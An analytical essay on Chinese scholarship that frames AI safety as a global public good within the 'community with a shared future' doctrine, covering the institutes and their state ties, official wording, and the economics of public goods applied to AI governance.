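# AI safety as a global public good and the "community with a shared future" in Chinese international-relations scholarship

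## The scholars, their institutes and the official vocabulary

Chinese scholars of international relations usually discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through two ideas. One is that AI safety, or AI itself, is a global public good, meaning a benefit that reaches people across countries and that nobody can withhold from others. The other is the "community with a shared future for mankind" (renlei mingyun gongtongti, 人类命运共同体), a Chinese foreign-policy doctrine that all peoples share one fate and that states should therefore consult, build and benefit jointly. The scholars use these ideas to argue for governing AI through the United Nations, helping developing countries use and regulate it, and managing its catastrophic risks together. The Chinese government makes much the same argument, often in identical words, and many of the scholars work at institutes that the state funds,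 staffs or guides.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI through misuse, accident, conflict or loss of control. Loss of control (shikong, 失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, gives examples of catastrophic risk that include AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, AI help with developing dangerous pathogens, and systems that escape human control.

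Some eminent Chinese academics take the last of these seriously. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people do nothing "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, Tsinghua's best-known scholar of technology policy, sorts AI risks by level in remarks that Geopolitechs published in English as *Xue Lan most LLMs in China are encapsulated*. He places carbon emissions and national security below the possibility that a general AI becomes uncontrollable and threatens the survival of human society. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected more such statements from both countries in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They looked for people who acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that the worry exists in China but not how common it is.

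Most of the scholarship deals with subjects other than catastrophic risk. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) started the journal *Global AI Innovative Governance* in June 2026. The eight articles in the first issue cover subjects including arms-control talks on autonomous weapons, Western think tanks, the European Union's AI Act, the strategies of developing countries, data security and the labelling of AI-generated content. None of the titles mentions catastrophe. In an opening message, Fudan's president, Jin Li, lists the editors' concerns: misuse, bias, data security, lost jobs, digital divides, conflicts of values and fragmented governance. He does not list loss of control, although the lead article calls for scientifically defined risk thresholds and safety "red lines".

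### The institutes

Fudan launched CGAIG, the youngest of the institutes that matter here, on 26 July 2025 at the opening of that year's World AI Conference, with what CGAIG calls "strong support from Shanghai municipal government". Jin Li leads the centre and Chen Zhimin, a vice president of the university, runs it, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). The announcement lists "international public goods" among the things the centre exists to provide, so the phrase was in its mission before its scholars had published anything. In July 2026 the centre acted as "China's representative institution" in founding a UN-supported network of training centres, according to CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). IIS Fudan, a neighbouring unit at the university, has been a designated policy-research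 partner of the foreign ministry since 2013.

The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), founded in 1960, are much older and have a simpler tie to the state. The Shanghai city government fully funds SIIS and decides its appointments, while the foreign ministry in Beijing issues most of the guidance on its research. Xin (2019), in *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks' Policy Influence*, describes this double line of command and finds, from a study of meetings on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, that SIIS was closer to the central ministries than to Shanghai's policymakers. SIIS calls itself a "foreign ministry-accredited policy advisory institution". It also runs a cyberspace centre jointly with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party's body for internet policy.

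Tsinghua has two institutes with overlapping staff. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) dates from November 2018, and its founding chair is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. CISS states that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". It is funded mainly by donations, according to its fundraising page, *Support Us*, which invites donors to help "amplify China's voice". Despite this private funding, CISS remains within the party's reach, because a deputy secretary of the university's party committee heads its management committee. Since October 2019 CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security, so its scholars have more experience than most in debating these subjects with Americans.

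The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) followed in April 2020. Xue Lan heads it and Yao chairs its academic committee. One of its stated aims is "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Caixin. He led the drafting of a 2024 report that describes AI safety as a global public good. Xiao Qian holds senior posts in both institutes.

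The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is part of China's intelligence service. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates CICIR's papers, describes it as "a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security". The Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by a US government unit that monitored foreign media, found that Chinese media rarely acknowledged the link. The one exception it noted was in 2009, when a journal of the state news agency called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. For CICIR's exact duties, the profile relies on Hong Kong magazines, one of which it describes as prone to sensationalism, so the affiliation is much better established than the details of its work. CICIR publishes *Contemporary International Relations*, a leading journal in the field. Li Yan, a CICIR director, wrote the lead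 article in Fudan's new journal.

These ties make the scholars poor independent sources on Chinese policy, but also worth reading, because they influence that policy too. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that senior academics in China often have more influence on policy than their American peers, since they fill the government's advisory bodies and company executives mostly stay quiet. Singer and colleagues also call academics main channels for policy ideas, but note that university presidents are generally party officials and that research priorities follow national objectives.

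### How official formulas enter academic writing

The Chinese Communist Party communicates policy partly through fixed phrases, or tifa (提法). Qian Gang, in the China Media Project's *Watchwords the life of the party* (2012), treats them as political signals that the party never uses carelessly. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a RAND Corporation study, explains that leaders debate a phrase in private and then announce it. Officials repeat it word for word, because a paraphrase would count as a change in the underlying judgement. Repeating it is also a display of loyalty (biaotai, 表态). "Community with a shared future for mankind" is one such phrase.

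Wang studied officials. Scholars are under looser discipline, but their incentives look similar. The state pays for much of their research, party committees oversee their institutes, and success with a formula can make a career. The China Story's *Destiny's Mixed Metaphors* goes further on the last point, arguing that how theorists refine the concept of "Shared Destiny" (another English name for the doctrine) will determine their "careers and livelihood".

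Zhang Dongdong's article *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The three global initiatives and a new approach to global AI governance", 2024) begins from three Chinese diplomatic programmes, the Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives, and calls them international public goods that China supplies to the world. Zhang, who teaches at a school of Marxism and had a grant from the Education Ministry, then identifies a development deficit, a security deficit and a civilization deficit in AI governance, one for each initiative. The article's remedy for insecurity is a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security. The same four adjectives appear in the same order in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the government's basic text on the subject. Because the deficits are defined to match the initiatives, it is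 hard to see what finding about AI could have changed the conclusion.

How much does such an article reveal about its author's beliefs? Very little, I̶n̶ ̶e̶i̶t̶h̶e̶r̶ in either direction.

Lecturers apply for the same grants and face the same editors whether they find the shared-future doctrine profound or empty, so they have reason to use the phrase either way. Its presence in an article is therefore weak evidence of what the author believes. Additions to the formula, such as a threshold, a named mechanism or a criticism of Chinese practice, are better evidence. Yao, for example, talks about elimination, which the formula does not require.

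The government also has less control over these phrases than it appears to from outside. In *Slogan Politics*, a book on three Chinese foreign-policy concepts including the shared-future community, Zeng argues that Beijing issues slogans partly to call for intellectual support, that academics help give them content, and that outside analysts vastly exaggerate the government's ability to unify their use. Yan Xuetong, a prominent Tsinghua scholar, complained in 2015 that writers were stretching diplomatic concepts, including an early regional version of the shared-future community, until foreigners could no longer understand China. Zichen Wang (2024) republished the complaint in *Yan Xuetong in 2015*, describing it as more relevant than ever.

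Official wording sometimes seems to start with the scholars. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Two years later nearly the same words appeared in the initiative Xi Jinping announced. Sheehan treats the later text as an echo of the earlier one. The order of events is consistent with experts influencing leaders, but does not prove that they did.

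### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety", meaning protection from accidents, and "security", meaning protection from attackers or rival states. A translator into English has to choose between them, which can make the text more specific than the Chinese. Senior party leaders spoke for years of making AI "anquan, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that they had national security and sovereign control in mind, though an English reader who sees "safe" there may think of runaway systems. China's early AI regulations required anquan evaluations of algorithms that were largely about politically sensitive content. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the sense is unclear.

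The official English version of the party's July 2024 Third Plenum decision calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a regulator. Neither translation makes clear which dangers the party meant. Sheehan concludes from the neighbouring clauses, which concern food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. An official explainer complicates that reading because it mentions jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

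The 2023 initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) has the same problem. Its official English version translates shehui anquan (社会安全), the safety of society, as "social security", which most English speakers would take to mean pensions. In that version, AI technologies are to become "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the English version of a 2025 document has "safety, reliability". This difference alone doesn't show a change of policy, because the Chinese wording may be the same. The official English also softens the doctrine's name by translating mingyun (命运), which means "fate" or "destiny", as "future".

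### The Global AI Governance Initiative and the later documents

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. The foreign ministry tied it to the shared-future doctrine the same day, in the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The text was still in use two years later, when China (2025) submitted it to a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva.

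The short text consists of a preamble and eleven proposals. The preamble calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and names a community with a shared future as the goal. Under the proposals, all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. The government opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which reads as a protest against American controls on chip exports. It asks for AI technology to be available on open-source terms.

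The government proposes joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised crime, and asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI. It also wants a system for testing AI according to levels of risk. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That clause is the closest the text comes to addressing loss of control, and it gives no method for keeping AI under control. The remaining proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethics review, decision-making by consensus and the use of AI to govern AI. The last proposal combines aid for developing countries with support for "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI".

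The Chinese version is sharper in places. Where the English opposes "using AI technologies" to manipulate public opinion, the Chinese opposes exploiting an advantage in AI technology to do so, which suggests that the leading AI powers are the target. The Chinese also asks suppliers to accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they serve, not only to abide by the law, as in the English. The English text does not use the terms "catastrophic" or "public good", set a deadline, or promise a sum of money.

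Later documents build on this one. Their dates help in interpreting the scholars' work, because a phrase that an academic used before the government did is better evidence of independent thought than one the academic first used the month after.

- **July 2024:** a UN General Assembly resolution, proposed by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity building.
- **September 2024:** China's own capacity-building plan for developing countries.
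- **26 July 2025:** China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity".
- **17 June 2026:** the State Council's white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, presented at a press conference covered in CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).
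- **16 July 2026:** the signing of the treaty that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai.
- **July 2026:** Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai.

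## What makes something a global public good, and whether AI safety qualifies

In economics, a good is public if one person's use of it does not leave less for others and the supplier cannot exclude people who do not pay. Markets will probably supply too little of such a good. The Chinese government's 2025 action plan uses a similar phrase more loosely, applying it to AI in general.

The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea of non-rivalry its mathematical form in 1954. With an ordinary good such as bread, the total amount X is the sum of what each person eats: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. With a collective good, everyone consumes the whole amount, so X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ. One person's consumption, in Samuelson's words, "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". A baker should bake another loaf if one customer values it at more than it costs, but a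 planner deciding whether to produce one more unit of a collective good should add up what it is worth to everybody and compare that sum with the cost. Samuelson presented the theory as a mathematical version of older Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian work.

Non-excludability means that nobody can keep non-payers from benefiting. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* shows that Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, was the first to define public goods by both conditions, in 1969, though textbooks tend to credit Samuelson with the whole definition. Thirty years earlier, Musgrave had explained in a footnote why exclusion matters. When many people pay for a service, any one of them can pay less without noticeably changing it. If they all reason this way, the money runs out, a problem economists now call free-riding.

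Goods with only one of the two properties need other remedies. An academic journal is a club good because another reader costs almost nothing, but the publisher can demand a subscription. Ocean fish are a common-pool resource because anyone may take them and each catch leaves fewer. Long and Woolley's *Global Public Goods* (2009) uses a sandwich as its example of a private good, which is both rival and excludable. A government can protect a fishery by requiring licences, but it cannot exclude people who have not paid from the benefits of a stable climate.

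In *Global Public Goods* (1999), a collection edited for the United Nations Development Programme, Kaul, Grunberg and Stern call a public good global if it benefits more than one group of countries, several population groups and preferably all, and both present and future generations. They also include "impure" public goods, which are only non-rival or only non-excludable, or have these properties only in part. This makes the category much larger and harder to define. Kaul adds that publicness is mostly not innate, because law and technology can change it, as happened when London began charging drivers to enter the city centre.

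### Free-riding among three countries

Suppose a safety measure costs 6 and brings a benefit of 4 to each of three countries. The total benefit is 12, so the world gains 6 if somebody pays. But a country that pays alone spends 6 to get 4, a loss of 2, so none will do it. If the three split the cost equally, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead.

The split is fragile because each country would prefer to let the other two pay. Two countries could pay 3 each and still gain 1 apiece, while the third would pay nothing and gain 4. If all three wait for the others to pay, the measure never happens.

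Scott Barrett, an economist who works on international agreements, describes the general form of this case in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The good costs more than any single country would gain from it but less than all of them would gain together. Barrett is fairly hopeful about such cases when the good is all-or-nothing, since countries then only have to coordinate their contributions, as European states did to build the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Providing the good is easier still if one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If one of the three had stood to gain 7, it could have paid the 6 itself and let the others benefit. The United States was in that position with polio vaccines.

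The problem is harder to solve when every country has to take the measure at home. Suppose each country's measure costs that country 6 and brings 4 to each of the three. If all of them act, each receives 12 and pays 6, for a net gain of 6. A country that drops out while the other two continue receives 8 and pays nothing. Dropping out leaves a country 2 better off whatever the others do, yet if all three drop out, they gain nothing. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and dividing the costs differently does not solve it. The countries need some way to punish whoever drops out.

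No authority can tax or fine states the way a national government can its citizens, so states have to enforce their agreements themselves. According to Barrett, two countries can often do this because each can credibly threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. The threat becomes less credible as the group grows, because the countries that carry it out also hurt themselves and the others that kept the agreement.

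The benefit of 4 in the example is a large assumption, because nobody has measured the danger. If each country valued the measure at only 2, the total would be 6, just enough to cover the cost. If the countries valued it at less than that, one that refused to pay would doubt that the measure was worth the money and would not see itself as free-riding. A treaty with penalties can deal with free-riders but does little to settle a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

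### How contributions add up

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the smallest or the largest contribution can instead set the level for everybody. If three countries make safety efforts of 9, 5 and 1, the level of safety is 15 if the efforts add up, 1 if the smallest sets the level, and 9 if the largest does.

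| Rule | Resulting level of safety | Where one more unit of effort helps | Agreement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | In any country (the level rises to 16) | Shared targets, with penalties for free-riders |
| Best shot | 9 | Only in the country at 9 (the level rises to 10) | Joint funding of the strongest effort, with access for the others |
| Weakest link | 1 | Only in the country at 1 (the level rises to 2) | Participation by everyone, with help for those who lag |

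Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), bases the opening chapters on the same distinction. Climate change and ozone depletion both follow the sum rule. A tonne of carbon dioxide, for example, does the same harm wherever it comes from. Governments have done far better with ozone, partly because the two treaties were designed differently. As Anomaly (2009) summarises Barrett's account in a review of the book, the Montreal Protocol on ozone imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, once enough others had joined, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly considers this explanation incomplete, because the chemicals that damage ozone had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. The same caution applies to AI, since penalties work best where compliance is cheap and there is not yet a cheap substitute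 for a more capable model.

Best-shot goods need only one success. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and the rest of the world then used them. But whoever pays for the research also chooses the problem. Barrett quotes vaccine researchers as saying that in 2000 only 10 per cent of global research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Similarly, a rich country's AI developers may fix the failures that affect their own customers and neglect those that appear only in a language with few speakers or in a poor country's hospitals.

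Disease eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all of them. If the weakest country's effort is at 1 and the next weakest's is at 5, four more units of effort in the weakest country raise everyone's level from 1 to 5, while four more in the leading country achieve nothing. Raising the level further requires both of the weaker countries to improve. Barrett doubts that an ordinary treaty suits such goods, since states may decline to join and eradication fails if even one of them does. The World Health Organization's regulations help a little because they bind every member that does not explicitly opt out. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to help the weakest country, which Chinese scholars emphasize when they argue for AI aid.

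### The parts of AI safety

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025) applies this theory to AI. Its sixteen authors came from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI and other institutions, with one author each from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. The paper distinguishes safe AI from the tools for producing it. Safe AI may benefit everyone, but owners may be able to withhold the standards, tests and expertise behind it, or these may run short.

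That distinction matters because "AI safety" covers several different things. The five in the table below are all non-rival, or nearly so, but they differ in whether an owner can exclude others from using them and in whether sharing them also helps make AI more powerful.

| Part | Excludable? | Can it raise capabilities? | How efforts add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Not once it is published | Often | Best shot |
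| Evaluation methods | Yes, if the owner keeps the test private | Sometimes | Best shot to invent, weakest link to apply |
| Incident reports | Yes, until the developer discloses them | Seldom, though they can help attackers | Sum |
| Restraint by frontier developers | No | No, but rivals may catch up | Weakest link among those able to build the system |
| Absence of catastrophe | No, if the catastrophe would be worldwide | No | Depends on the danger |

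**Published research** looks like a textbook public good, since any number of people can read a paper. But the researchers, money and computing power behind it are rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues note. A larger difficulty is what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can help people supervise AI but also build riskier applications. Reliability work and some alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals people intend, also improve the product. Publishing such work gives competitors both the safety benefit and the commercial or military benefit, so a government has good reason to hesitate.

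**Evaluation methods** test what a model can do and how it behaves. Blomquist and colleagues include testing protocols, along with shutdown mechanisms and access controls, in the work that developers can separate from capability research. They exclude evaluations that themselves require sophisticated AI reasoning. A published test loses value if developers train their models on the questions, so its owners may prefer to share it only with selected partners, which would make it a club good.

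Common test standards are easier to agree on than most other AI safety measures. Barrett observes that a standard generally becomes more valuable to each country as others adopt it. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, need little policing to use a shared language, because they all benefit from it. But a common test only helps governments identify dangerous models. They would face the prisoners' dilemma again in any agreement not to release models that fail.

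**Incident reports** describe accidents, misuse or dangerous behaviour, and everyone can learn from them once they circulate. But the developer may be the only party that knows about an incident, and reporting it risks embarrassment and legal trouble while mostly benefiting others. Public health has the same problem. In Barrett's account, Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which let the disease spread and stopped other countries from protecting themselves. They broke no international rule on reporting, because the health regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments have since improved those regulations. A duty to report AI incidents would need a similarly careful definition of what counts, and perhaps a trusted intermediary to remove details useful to attackers. Blomquist and colleagues suggest such intermediaries for sharing sensitive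 safety work in general.

**Restraint** means that a frontier developer, a company building the most capable systems, delays or forgoes a system it cannot make safe. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, including competitors, but only the developer loses sales. Its restraint may achieve little if a less careful company builds the same system a few months later. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Barrett describes a similar problem in environmental policy, where pollution cuts by one group of countries shift dirty industry to another.

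This is a weakest-link problem only among the few who can currently build such systems. A country with no frontier developer cannot weaken restraint at the frontier, though it can still be a weak link in other ways, for instance by hosting criminals who misuse a model that someone else trained. The small number of frontier developers gives some grounds for hope, if Barrett is right that small groups can enforce agreements more easily. But enforcement depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing, and Blomquist and colleagues list verification among the unsolved problems.

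The absence of catastrophe fits the definition best. If people keep control of advanced AI, one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's, and no government could reserve the benefit for its own citizens. Preventing smaller disasters fits less well. An AI-enabled attack on one country's power grid might harm millions of people but leave most of the world untouched, and a hostile state might even welcome it, so protection against such an attack is largely a national public good.

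Protection from worldwide AI dangers therefore qualifies as a global public good, but the work needed to achieve it qualifies much less clearly. Calling all of AI safety a public good can hide where someone has to give something up.

### Climate, nuclear safety and health

Blomquist and colleagues look to other fields to ask how governments might cooperate on AI safety. One is climate policy, where countries disagreed about fairness. Developing countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries, and negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". AI safety requirements could raise the same fear in countries that have so far benefited little from AI. Blomquist and colleagues also cite critics who see seemingly neutral climate rules as a means of control by powerful states.

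The comparison with climate change is weaker when it comes to who has to take part. Emissions come from everywhere, so a climate treaty that covers only some countries misses a large share of them. The most capable AI systems come from a handful of places, so an agreement among a few states could cover much of the danger from those systems as long as other countries remain well behind, though it would not by itself address fairness.

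Blomquist and colleagues conclude that global measures can be built from national and regional ones, and that starting locally keeps it clear who is responsible. In nuclear safety, the United States improved its own rules after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, and that experience later informed international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way.

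This advice is sensible for ordinary failures but less comforting for catastrophic AI risk, because the historical pattern depends on accidents small enough to learn from. The authors warn that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be far harder than building them in, and that the chance to correct mistakes may disappear. They don't explain how a gradual approach could move fast enough in that case.

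Health policy shows that public goods don't always reach the people who need them. Medical knowledge spreads, and every country gains when another detects an outbreak early, yet governments and companies failed to distribute COVID-19 vaccines fairly. The benefits of AI safety knowledge could be just as uneven, since a ministry may be able to download every published evaluation but have no staff who can run one.

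### Doubts and open questions

The most serious doubt raised in the March 2025 analysis is that if AI safety becomes the duty of all humanity, the leading companies and states can more easily shift responsibility to everyone else. People often hold these few actors responsible now, which makes it clear who should act. Blomquist and colleagues, who raise this danger themselves, propose keeping clear lines of responsibility at each level of government. This is especially important for AI because a country without a frontier developer cannot do a frontier developer's share of the safety work.

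Companies might also spend less on safety research if governments expect them to give the results away. Some could present ordinary product improvements as safety work, which critics call "safety-washing". Blomquist and colleagues ask for measurements that would expose it. They also ask which minimum safety requirements every country must meet, how states can verify one another's conduct without revealing secrets, and who should pay. Another of their questions is how much the language of global public goods has ever driven collective action.

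### Whether the label helps

Long and Woolley studied how UN bodies and their advisers used the term "global public good", and concluded that it is "better understood as a rhetorical device than as an analytical tool". Their main complaint is that the more abstractly a good is described, the more public it appears, which obscures practical conflicts over money and access. For example, everyone can enjoy health without using it up, but a surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time.

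The same complaint applies to AI safety. One person's protection from catastrophe doesn't reduce anyone else's, but a skilled evaluator can test only so many models in a week. Long and Woolley also object that talk of "stability" can hide a preference for one particular system. With AI, much depends on whose safety is at stake, because anquan can include control of political content. Anomaly argues that the framework works for outcomes that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments. That clearly covers preventing a worldwide loss of control but not filtering political speech.

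Barrett gives the best reply, since he never treats the label as a solution. Ozone protection and climate protection are both global public goods, yet governments have succeeded in protecting the ozone layer and struggled to protect the climate. It helps to analyse who gains, who can free-ride, and whether the outcome depends on the sum of all efforts, the best single effort or the worst. Long and Woolley take a similar position, since they too want researchers to examine exclusion, rivalry and public provision separately. A government that calls AI safety a global public good without saying who will pay, or what happens to those who refuse, has not solved the problem in the three-country example, where there was 12 to gain and no country was willing to spend 6.

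## What Chinese texts call a public good in AI

Chinese officials and scholars apply the phrase "international public good" (guoji gonggong chanpin, 国际公共产品) to at least four things: AI safety, AI technology itself, the proposals and institutions China offers for governing AI, and the models and training China makes available abroad. Only some of these meet the economic definition. The Chinese wording may explain the wider use, because chanpin ordinarily means a product that somebody makes and supplies, while economists also count conditions such as a stable climate as public goods.

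### Four uses of the phrase

Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach and strategic practices in advancing global AI security governance"), write about "enlarging the supply of AI safety public goods". They mean things that help with safety, such as guidelines or monitoring equipment. Suppliers can withhold some of these, so not all of them meet the economic definition of a public good, as protection from a worldwide catastrophe does.

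Xi Jinping applied the phrase to the technology itself in April 2025, when he told a Politburo study session that AI "can be an international public good that benefits humanity". Three months later, the government's action plan called AI an international public good without the "can be". The April wording is easier to defend because it can express an aim, while current AI is a mixture of public and private goods. Any number of people can use a published algorithm, but running a model takes chips and electricity that other users then go without, and a company can close a customer's account. If law and technology largely decide how public a good is, as Kaul argues, governments could choose to make more of AI public.

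The third use covers what China proposes. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the speech that opened the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) described China as a committed provider of international public goods in AI. His examples were a UN resolution, a capacity-building plan, a cooperation initiative called "AI Plus" and the proposal for WAICO. A published proposal is non-rival and non-excludable, like any published document, but any protection comes from what states do after reading it. An organisation can reserve benefits for its members, which would make those benefits club goods.

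The fourth use covers models and training, and the official texts are vaguest here. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Johanna Costigan quotes a line about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South" from a plan by China's main economic planning agency. A model that anyone can download comes much closer to the definition of a public good than a place on a training course, which is rival because only one official can take it. Xi praised open source in the July speech but did not include any models in his list of public goods.

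### From American hegemony to Chinese provision

The loose usage has a history in international-relations theory, where scholars mainly asked who would supply order. The American economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy stays stable only if some country bears the cost of stabilising it, for example by managing financial crises and keeping trade open. Others developed this into hegemonic stability theory, in which a single dominant power supplies the public goods and smaller countries enjoy them. Ju Jiandong, Peng Wan and Yu Xinding (2020) observe that academic debate about the theory has faded but the underlying belief still influences discussions of global governance (*"三足鼎立"的新全球化双层治理体系*, "A new two-tier system of globalised governance on three legs").

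Chinese scholars borrowed the theory's vocabulary but disputed the role it gave the United States. Xin Benjian (2002) used both halves of the theory in the title of an early essay, *全球公共產品與美國霸權* ("Global public goods and American hegemony"). In *共生安全* ("Symbiotic security"), Cheng Ming and Liu Xuelian (2020) argue that American security guarantees resemble club goods, or side benefits of something the United States provides for itself, and can disappear when American strategy changes. Cheng Yonglin and Huang Liangxiong (2018) use a game-theoretic model in *霸权衰退、公共品供给与全球经济治理* ("Hegemonic decline, public-goods supply and global economic governance") and conclude that a hegemon can keep the system stable only by supplying public goods together with other large powers. Ju and colleagues also want shared supply, through a mix of global and regional bodies.

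In January 2017 the American political scientist Joseph Nye recast the argument as the "Kindleberger trap". He warned that the United States might lose the will to supply public goods before China had the strength to, and that the world economy, and perhaps even peace, would suffer. The warning suited Chinese writers who wanted a larger role for their country, because it implied that China should provide more. Cai Cuihong and Yu Dahao (2023), both at Fudan University, start from it in *中国"三大倡议"的全球治理逻辑及实践路径* ("The global-governance logic and practical path of China's three initiatives"). They argue that Western supply is shrinking and that Washington has increasingly turned existing public goods to private use. In their view, China can fill the gap with the same three initiatives that Zhang Dongdong later applied to AI.

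Cai and Yu cite Samuelson for the two economic conditions but require only "a certain degree" of each. They sort international public goods into security, production, institutional and knowledge goods. Their examples include treaties, aid and international law, but also "security concepts" and shared ideas. They argue that each of the three initiatives works as all four kinds of good at once. Because their definition includes concepts, a government can supply a public good by announcing a concept, and a major diplomatic speech could count as supplying almost every kind.

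Cai and Yu write that the initiatives will work only if other countries accept and use them, and that without supporting measures, critics will find them easy to misrepresent. They also report that foreign analysts have moved from asking what China intends by the security initiative to asking whether China can carry it out.

The image of China as a provider of public goods was common well before scholars applied it to AI. Huang He and Dai Liting (2018), in *"一带一路"公共产品与中国特色大国外交* ("Belt and Road public goods and major-country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics"), describe Belt and Road public goods as an extremely important step towards a community with a shared future. They define these goods as ones whose cost the participating countries share, a condition that later writing about AI tends to leave out. Wang Fei and Cheng Xin (2024), in *国内区域性公共产品研究透视* ("Research in China on regional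 public goods"), surveyed 330 Chinese papers on regional public goods alone and found that "China's solutions" for supplying them was one of three main themes.

Liu Yi (2016) argues in *Global Public Goods and The Role of Emerging Power* that leading states expect others to free-ride and plan for it when they decide what to supply, because they are pursuing their own strategic aims. Liu interprets China's invitation to its neighbours to free-ride on its growth in this way, and advises Beijing to combine "supply" with "marketing". This account explains why a state might be eager to supply a good for everyone, which the three-country example in the previous section could not explain. The supplier also gains influence, which is a private good.

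### The Action Plan of July 2025

The Chinese government applied this vocabulary to AI in *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), whose English text describes AI as an international public good in its first sentence. Thirteen points follow, and most concern spreading AI through industry, public services, data, computing infrastructure and help for developing countries.

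Point ten deals with anquan. The government calls for prompt research into risks, a system for testing and assessing them, and management by category and level. It wants countries to share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. It also wants developers to make AI easier to interpret, spend more on safety technology and manage the security of training data, and it calls for a system to trace AI services so that they are harder to misuse. In other points, it proposes safety standards through existing international bodies, regular security evaluations of AI in public services, and platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments.

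Several of these measures, such as sharing threat information and recognising each other's tests, address real public-good problems. But the government addresses "all parties", without assigning any task to a particular country or setting a date. Although the plan repeats the word "controllability", it does not mention loss of control. It also has no clause calling on frontier developers to delay or withhold a system that they cannot make safe, although such restraint is the hardest part of AI safety to supply.

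The omission is consistent with the opening sentence. If safety is the public good, the leading developers owe the world restraint, and a company that races ahead while others are careful is a free-rider. Treating AI itself as the public good means instead that the leading countries owe the world access, and whoever keeps the technology to itself is at fault. American controls on chip exports then look like hoarding something that belongs to everyone. In the plan, the government wants countries to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers", and Liu and Xu argue that no country should base its progress in AI on limiting another's right to develop.

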